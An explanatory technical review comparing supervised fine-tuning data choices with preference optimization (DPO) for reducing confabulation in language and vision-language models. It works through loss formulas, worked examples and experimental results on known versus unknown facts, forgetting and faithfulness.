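# Supervised data or preference training: which does more to reduce confabulation in AI models

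## What is confabulation, and how do the two kinds of training act on it?

Confabulation is when an AI model fluently states something false or unsupported as if it were known. Most papers call it hallucination. It occurs in language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in vision-language models, which do the same with an image as part of the input. Developers can try to reduce it by changing the supervised data, which are the examples a model learns to imitate, or by using preference optimization, which trains the model to favour some answers over others. Comparisons of the two methods differ in their conclusions, partly because they count different things.

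NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" in this broad sense. Its definition covers false content stated confidently, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. NIST regards all of this as a natural result of how models reproduce the statistical patterns of their training text, since a likely continuation may be false.

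Researchers are less settled on the term. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. The other definitions could count "I don't know" as a hallucination, which matters a lot when the training under test teaches a model to say exactly that. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought "I don't know" answers should be kept separate from hallucinations, and 4 said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues also propose using "confabulation" more narrowly, to mean a wrong answer that no change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling settings will correct. Most papers in their audit never tried rewordings, so the training literature would be hard to sort that way, and the broad sense is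 the workable one.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model can confabulate when it answers from memory, with no document to consult. For example, it might write that hunters wiped out the Parisian Tiger in 1885, though no such animal existed (*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, 2025).

A model can also depart from evidence supplied with the question. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. 1998 is correct, but the answer still fails as a report of the text because it lacks grounding, meaning that it is not based on the supplied evidence. Teaching the model more true facts would not obviously help here, and might make it more likely to depart from the text.

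When a model answers a question about an image wrongly, the error may be one of grounding or of memory. A model that describes a dog where there is none has made a grounding error. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines memory errors, using clear pictures and questions that need outside knowledge. In its example, the untrained model wrongly answers "Moravia" to a question beyond its knowledge.

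### The order of training

Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which follows, the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts, token by token. The data mixture is the kinds, sources and proportions of those examples. Preference optimization comes next and trains the model on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

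*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version that answers without a long reasoning trace, SFT used about 2.15 million prompts and preference optimization used about 260,000.

Many pipelines, this one included, end with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each against a reference solution or a set of tests. A common algorithm, GRPO, reinforces the answers that score above the average for that group. Some developers go straight from SFT to this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains one such choice by saying that every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, so the model could be trained without a learned reward model and its noise.

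This is a third method, related to preference training but distinct from it because it relies on a checker's verdict instead of anyone's preference. The distinction is less clear for chat prompts, where Ettinger and colleagues used another language model as the judge, which looks a lot like a preference. A biography has no ready-made test suite, so anyone applying the method to factual prose must first build a fact-checker and then rely on its verdicts.

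### The two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For SFT it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any document or image, and $y$ is the answer to imitate. The answer has $|y|$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it assigns to the next token of the answer. $D$ is the set of training examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, so if $D$ contains a wrong date, reproducing it lowers the loss.

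Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the form of preference training that most of the comparisons use. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave its loss, which can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

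$D$ now holds preference pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the one produced by SFT, and $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of it. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much training has changed the probability of a whole answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

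The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older and more laborious procedure. Developers train a separate reward model on people's choices, then train the language model to maximize its reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues took the known optimal solution of that problem and solved it for the reward, which equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the standard statistical model of pairwise choice (Bradley–Terry), the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so the prompt-only term cancels. The result is the loss above, which requires no separate reward model.

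### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks what year a bridge opened. The chosen answer is 1932, which is correct, and the rejected answer is 1923. The numbers are invented, and $\beta$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Probability of 1932 | Probability of 1923 | All other answers | SFT loss on 1932 | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
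| 1932 rises, 1923 falls | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 0.29 |

The SFT loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of 1932, so it falls only when that probability rises. It contains no term for 1923, whose probability falls only because probabilities must add up to 1.

The DPO loss starts at 0.69, because both ratios equal 1, the logarithm in the formula is 0 and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. When the probability of 1932 rises to 0.60 and that of 1923 drops to 0.15, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.5. The chosen answer has gained on the rejected one by a factor of three, $\sigma(\log 3)$ is 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. In the last row the ratios are one half and one sixth, which also differ by a factor of three, so the loss is again 0.29, though the correct answer is half as likely as it was at the start. The loss depends only on how much the chosen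 answer has gained relative to the rejected one. The missing probability has gone to other answers, and the loss is the same whether those are "I don't know" or a third, unsupported year.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as common for both the chosen and rejected answers to lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to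 other spellings of "yes". The risk is greatest when the chosen and rejected answers are similar, as a factual answer and its near-miss often are. None of these experiments measured factual errors, so they don't show how much confabulation displacement causes.

### Who wrote the training text

On-policy data is text written by the model being trained, while off-policy data is text written by people or other models. Strictly, a model's own output becomes off-policy as soon as an update changes the model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test that suits fine-tuning, in which an answer is on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold.

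Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is typically off-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it did not generate. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) explains that every token of every example carries a training signal, which is efficient when the examples are close to what the model would write anyway, but that training hard on very different examples can damage unrelated abilities and even performance on the target task.

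But the source of the text and the choice of loss are independent decisions, and it is easy to credit one with the effect of the other. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, pulled them apart. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters by SFT on a larger model's correct answers, by SFT on the model's own correct answers, and by GRPO. GRPO did the least damage to other tasks. Yet SFT on answers that the model wrote afresh at the start of each pass through the data also cut the damage substantially, so much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning belonged to its on-policy text. (The tests were of accuracy and safety, not confabulation as such.)

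DPO can use either kind of text. The original recipe samples both answers from the SFT model, but many developers reuse public collections of pairs. Yang and colleagues argue that off-policy chosen answers are close to useless to DPO, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model makes an answer almost unreachable if that model gives it almost no probability. Their proof covers only the limit where the probability goes to zero, which a real model never quite reaches, so "hard to learn" is a safer reading than their "never". To address the problem, they had GPT-4V correct the model's own image descriptions, then ran SFT on the corrections and on reference answers to raise the probability of both before running DPO. The result counts as a DPO method, but part of its effect comes from the supervised stage.

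### How studies count confabulation

For long answers the usual measure is factual precision, the share of separate claims that are correct. *FActScore* (2023) breaks an answer $y$ into a set $A_y$ of short claims and checks each one against a knowledge source $C$ such as Wikipedia:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

A model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it responds to, so prompts where it abstains (declines to answer) are not counted. *FActScore* warns that a model can therefore score higher by answering fewer questions or stating fewer facts.

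Other studies report the number of false claims, which rises with answer length even when precision stays constant. This matters because preference training often lengthens answers. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the language model Llama-2 7B wrote short biographies with an average of 14.4 correct and 22.0 false claims, a precision of 39.1%. After SFT on biographies it had generated itself, false claims fell slightly to 21.8, but correct claims fell further to 13.4, so precision dropped to 37.9%, though these differences are small.

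One measure for short questions is the truthful rate, the share that a model either answers correctly or rightly declines. Song and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question before training and counted the fact as known if at least 70% were correct. Declining a question adds to the rate only if the fact was unknown; otherwise it is over-refusal. On the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, without worked examples in the prompt, SFT raised the truthful rate from 47.6% to 67.1%, while DPO raised it to 57.4%. SFT's gain came entirely from refusals, since correct answers fell from 45.8% to 34.4% of all questions. DPO raised correct answers to 51.9% but hardly taught the model to decline. Which method is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

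The standard measure of confabulation in image descriptions is the rate of invented objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced this measure as CHAIR, which has two versions: the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and the share of sentences that mention at least one such object. If a two-sentence description names five objects and one is absent from the image, the first version gives 20% and the second 50%. Neither version counts errors in colour or number, or penalises a description for leaving out most of the scene.

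### Three meanings of "does more"

Even with an agreed measure, "which does more" can be three different questions, and studies answer different ones.

Ettinger and colleagues tested SFT and DPO using the same preferred answers, which came from a strong model, Qwen3 32B. Continued SFT on these answers lowered the average over a set of general benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO raised it to 72.9 when the same answers were paired with rejected answers from a much weaker model. The benchmarks are mostly mathematics, reasoning and code, however, and DPO also had the rejected answers to learn from. Any comparison of this type has that asymmetry unless the supervised side is given something to compensate.

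Researchers can instead hold the objective fixed and change the examples. Lin and colleagues ran SFT on Llama-2 7B twice, once with biographies the model had written from memory and once with biographies it had written using retrieved documents. Any difference between the two resulting models must come from the text. This design can show that data composition matters, but it cannot rank composition against preference training, which the experiment does not include.

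Another approach is to measure what each stage adds in a full pipeline, which is closest to the decision a developer faces. In a single run on a 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues recorded an average of 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. DPO therefore adds 2.6 points when training ends there and 2.2 when reinforcement learning follows. Because DPO always came after SFT, these figures don't show how well it would work in place of SFT. A later stage can also undo the gains of an earlier one. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 7B model without reasoning traces scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after the final reinforcement learning. PopQA accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer, so these scores don't show whether the lost correct answers became refusals or confabulations.

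## How do the facts in supervised data cause or prevent confabulation?

In supervised fine-tuning, false answers teach a model false facts. True answers can also cause confabulation if they contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Developers run this risk whenever people or stronger models write the training answers, because those answers can include facts the model lacks.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

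The standard test comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question ten times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and each time recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact highly known if the top answer was always right, maybe known if it was sometimes right, weakly known if only sampled answers were ever right, and unknown if no answer was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

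They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so a correct answer had to come from pretraining. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. A straight line fits the pattern well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy (in percent):

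$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The model answered every question, so wrong answers rose by the same amount.

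Removing the examples with facts the model didn't already know made almost no difference if training stopped when accuracy peaked, but it prevented most of the later decline. Such examples therefore do little harm until the model learns them.

A model trained only on maybe-known facts answered 43.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on highly known facts. Most of the difference came from maybe-known test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% compared with 60.1%. Filtering the training data to keep only the facts a model knows best therefore leaves it recalling less than it could.

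### What happens to facts the model already knew

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with a sharper split between known and unknown facts. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training data contained only known facts, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points lower than when trained only on known facts. The drop was larger for "maybe-known" facts, which the model knew less reliably. Accuracy on these fell from about 64% to 43% on the 1.5B model.

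Kaplan and colleagues treat this as forgetting, and borrow a remedy called self-distillation from research on models that learn tasks in sequence. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, freeze a copy as the "teacher", and continue on the full mixture with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher},j}\,\middle\|\,p^{(\tau)}_{\theta,j}\right)\right]$$

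$M$ is the set of token positions in a training example, and $p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher},j}$ and $p^{(\tau)}_{\theta,j}$ are the two models' next-token probabilities at position $j$. The temperature $\tau$, here 0.5, controls how peaked those probabilities are. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$, here 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn a new answer, but the penalty discourages changes to its other predictions.

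| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |
| Self-distillation, known and unknown facts | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only, known and unknown facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the drop from peak accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tried four methods that limit how much the model's weights change, rather than its predictions, and none kept held-out accuracy above 83.4%.

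The last row shows a different remedy. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it lost little of what it already knew. This suits a developer who wants to teach a style and no facts. For the larger models, however, they write in an appendix that restricting training to the attention block was not enough, and that they had to train only one part of it.

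Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that contains facts only incidentally. With standard SFT, accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% after five. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. They report a 7.4-point drop for standard SFT, measured from the peak, but the drop from the starting accuracy is 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions.

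Standard SFT would have matched or beaten both remedies on this measure if training had stopped after the third epoch. But a judge model rated its answers highest after the fourth epoch, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%. At that point, the judge rated its answers above the reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. Differences of a point or two are within the noise.

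### Guessing, capacity or interference

Researchers cite a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the view that training a model to imitate answers teaches it to guess. If those answers contain facts the model lacks, it learns to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation for why learning some facts can lower accuracy on others, because the damage spread to kinds of question that were absent from training. Learning new facts about where places are could lower accuracy on who founded what, though the effect was less than half as large as on the kinds of question used in training.

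Kaplan and colleagues argue that a new fact disturbs only old facts that the model represents in a similar way. They favor this explanation, called interference, over another possible one, limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones as storage fills up.

To separate the three explanations, the researchers taught the model invented places paired with real countries. Some places had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question and the same number of facts, and the model learned all of them. With a million new facts, the model's score on real places fell by 39 points after training on the name-like labels and by no more than 4 after training on the random identifiers. If the cause were a lack of storage or a general habit of guessing, both sets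 should have done similar damage, since they were the same size and every fact in them was new to the model.

The damage also shrank as the labels became less like names. With 10,000 facts, the drop was 10.3 points for name-like labels, 7.2 when random tokens replaced one piece of each name, 3.8 when they replaced two, and 2.1 for fully random identifiers. The more damaging labels were also the ones whose internal representations in the model, measured before fine-tuning, more closely resembled those of real cities.

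Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has an internal vector, its key, that leads to the stored answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the two keys, $u_y$ is the output vector for answer $y$, $a_j$ is the new subject's answer, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. Angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the similarity of the two keys. Milan's country is forgotten once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy". The formula also suggests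 why a penalty on predictions works better than one on weights, since forgetting depends on how the answer scores shift, not on how far the weights move.

The account predicts the amount of damage poorly, though. Kaplan and colleagues derive a rule from it: the risk to an old fact grows with the sum of its squared similarities to all the new ones. Random identifiers still had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for name-like labels. Taken literally, the rule implies that a million identifiers should do more damage than 10,000 name-like labels, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative.

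The experiment is good evidence about lost knowledge but little evidence about whether a model guesses when it never knew the answer. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model answered the question correctly before training, but a guessing habit would show mainly on questions it could never answer. The habit could also be selective, since a model might learn to invent countries for strings that look like identifiers and still treat real place names as before.

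### Questions the model never knew

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this case. Their hypothesis is that a model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning one spread of answers that fits all such questions as well as possible:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

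$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues call $P$ an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model defaults to it when a test question is unfamiliar.

They tested the idea by training Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions stayed evenly spread. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C. On trivia questions, a model trained on ordinary answers to unfamiliar questions gave wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions, while one trained to answer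 them with "I don't know" abstained. This supports Schulman's argument where the model never knew the answer, so guessing and interference probably both occur, but on different kinds of question.

The same effect occurs in training on rewards. Kang and colleagues gave the model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also earned −3, but declined to answer them when declining earned 0.

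Learned reward models can confabulate too. Kang and colleagues trained one on biographies written by GPT-3.5, and it greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar people. They trained another on biographies sampled from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model it was built on. Because the sampled answers about unfamiliar people were mostly wrong, this reward model learned to score such answers low. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text and 47% for SFT alone. The SFT model had no signal about truth, so its gap to the others doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The 11-point difference between the two reward models comes from their training data alone, so data composition also matters in preference training.

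Fine-tuning data shapes confabulation but is not its only source. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its data, it also became overconfident in wrong answers about people it had never seen.

### Replaying old facts, and the type of new ones

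Mixing some old facts into the new data, known as replay, does not reliably protect the other old facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse. The damage came much faster than in the experiments on larger models, perhaps because this model had only 44 million parameters and had seen nothing but biographies. But the 15-point fall that Kaplan and colleagues measured also occurred when known facts made up half the data.

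When the known facts appear in training may matter more. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained a model only on unknown facts about invented people, then finished with known facts, which made up 20% of the total. Its accuracy on known test facts was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known facts through the data worked less well. Finishing on known facts also helped with types of fact that the added examples did not cover, so the benefit does not come only from rehearsal.

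Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of unknown facts can be a poor guide to the harm they do. The invented people in their study had four attributes (birth year, death year, field of study and university). When all the training facts about one attribute were unknown and those about the other three were known, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. A small proportion of unknown facts did little harm if the data also included some known facts about the same attribute, but without those, even a small number did severe damage. A dataset made up mostly of known facts could therefore still reduce accuracy on a topic where it contains none.

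The damage spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on reasoning tasks worded like the one that contained unknown facts, and by 6 to 7 points on tasks worded differently. Whether the meaning matched made little difference. This fits the interference account and suggests that the spillover Gekhman and colleagues saw need not come from the model learning to guess.

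Researchers agree less about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the name in the question, but Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable and traced the damage to the feed-forward layers. Reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation, because when Dang and colleagues added a penalty that held the attention layers' outputs steady, errors on real-world questions fell even though attention to the names dropped further.

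Leaving out unknown facts is not a complete safeguard either. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on maybe-known facts, and 21% of its highly known facts slipped to a lower category. For Llama 3 8B the figure was 14%. Part of this is noise, because some facts change category even when the same model is tested twice. The training also helped with facts it did not include, and 31% of Qwen2's weakly known facts moved to a higher category. Li and colleagues then ran a second round of training on the improved facts, mixed with some highly known ones.

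### What a data builder can do

Filtering by familiarity is simple for one-line answers but harder for long ones, which usually mix known and unknown claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to deal with this on 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. The paper's own method splits each answer into claims and has a stronger model write five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

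The table gives results for Qwen3 4B on 500 biographies.

| Training answers | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the base model | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Written by the base model, then fact-checked | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original, minus claims the model gives low probability | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Original, minus claims the model cannot recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

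Removing low-probability claims seems to offer the best trade-off. The model stated about as many supported claims as before, while unsupported ones fell from roughly 9,000 to 6,100. Removing claims that the model could not recall gave much higher precision, but it halved the number of supported claims and led the model to refuse half the biographies. Most of those refusals were for people about whom the standard model confabulated. On a broader set of 500 topics, the same method raised the supported share of claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the model refused 55 times and stated about a quarter fewer supported claims.

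Training on the model's own answers, as Lin and colleagues did in *FLAME*, did not help here. Such answers contain fewer facts that are new to the model, but they also repeat its mistakes. Fact-checking the answers first helped, but many supported claims were lost.

Becker and colleagues also varied only the share of known claims, with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals in every training set. On biographies, 39.1% of claims were supported when none of the factual claims in the training answers were known, 39.5% when half were, and 51.8% when all were. Refusals rose from 4 to 13 to 214. The blind-guess account could explain these results, because once the training answers contain no unknown claims, the remaining unfamiliar examples are mostly refusals, so the model falls back on refusing. The training answers also differed somewhat in length, and the test covered only one model, so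 the jump between half and all may not be typical.

Filtering whole examples has a mixed record. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) tested a method called NOVA, which samples ten answers to each prompt and favours training examples whose answer agrees with them. NOVA raised the average score on three factual benchmarks from 73.0 to 74.9 for Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

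PRISM itself keeps the examples and makes the model less certain of doubtful claims. Each sentence in a training answer gets a risk score between 0 and 1 for how poorly supported it is, and inherits a higher score from any sentence it directly depends on. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\left[-\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens in factual passages. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score in those passages and zero elsewhere. It is also zero unless the target is the model's top choice and would remain so after the correction. The added term grows steeply as $p_t$ approaches 1, so it mainly discourages near-certainty.

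The average factual score rose from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B, from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B. The gain for Qwen3 4B is hard to tell from noise, since the model scored below plain SFT at two of the four values of $\lambda$ that Xu and colleagues tried. All three benchmarks supply the model with documents, so they test grounding more than memory.

Stopping training early takes the least effort of any measure and needs no labels for what the model knows. It works best when the data teach a single task. Gekhman and colleagues point out that in a broad mixture, performance on different tasks may peak at different times.

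Limiting drift with self-distillation avoids that problem but requires running a second model during training. The evidence for it covers only facts the model already knew, and it may not reduce guessing about facts the model didn't know. Its penalty is also closely related to the one that keeps preference training near its reference model. That penalty may partly explain cases where DPO damages a model's knowledge less than ordinary SFT does, and a similar one can be added to SFT.

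In their one comparison with later training stages, Becker and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. On their broader set of topics, SFT on answers with unrecalled claims removed produced a model whose claims were supported 82.7% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the official model after SFT, 76.6% after DPO and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On biographies, the filtered model scored 47.3%, compared with 30.7%, 45.7% and 51.8% for the same three stages, but it made only 3,730 supported claims, compared with 5,230 for the DPO model. The official models were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method. Becker and colleagues also did not test whether DPO would add to the gains from filtering. Preference pairs can contain facts that are new to the model too, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DPO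 might then do similar harm.

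## When does training on one task make a model less faithful on another?

Supervised data can cause confabulation through negative transfer as well as through unfamiliar facts. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a model worse at another. For example, a model trained to chat may stop keeping to the document it is given, even if it forgets none of the facts it knew.

To measure this, researchers can train one copy of a model on task A, another on task B and a third on both, then compare their scores. The transfer from A to B is

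$$T_{A\to B}=s_B(A,B)-s_B(B)$$

where $s_B$ is the score on task B after training on the tasks in brackets. Transfer is negative when the result is below zero. $T_{B\to A}$ compares scores on task A in the same way, and can have a different sign. Neither figure isolates the added task perfectly. If the total number of examples stays fixed, adding A removes some examples of B, and if the total grows, the model trains for longer. Some studies instead train on B and then on A, and test B before and after. Losses may look worse in that design because the model has stopped practising B.

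### Following instructions and keeping to the source

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the before-and-after design in *Dancing in Chains*. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then trained it on about 257,000 general instructions with answers. GPT-4 rated how well the model followed instructions, from 0 to 1. For abstractive tasks, where the model writes its own sentences, a separate model judged whether the supplied text supported them. For extractive tasks, where the model should copy a phrase from the passage, an answer counted as faithful if it appeared there.

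Instruction following rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on abstractive tasks and much less on extractive ones. On the abstractive tasks, overlap with the reference answers barely changed (0.34 to 0.32), so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the drop in faithfulness. The model also got worse at following the prompts' instruction to add no new information, even though its instruction following improved overall.

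In one test, the model had to summarize a guide to drawing a spider web. Before the instruction training, it gave some of the steps. Afterwards, it called the guide a simple tutorial and a great way to practise drawing. The guide doesn't support those claims, but they aren't plainly false, so some of the drop in faithfulness may come from padding rather than invented facts.

The instruction data contained long answers, and the model's own answers grew longer during training, which left more room for unsupported sentences. Wu and colleagues therefore scored two groups separately: answers no longer than the reference, and answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups but further in the second, so length explains only part of the loss.

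The reverse experiment started from Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that already followed instructions well. Training it on the passage-based tasks made it more faithful but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49. Answer length mattered here too. On one set of instructions, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% among answers that were of similar length before and after training.

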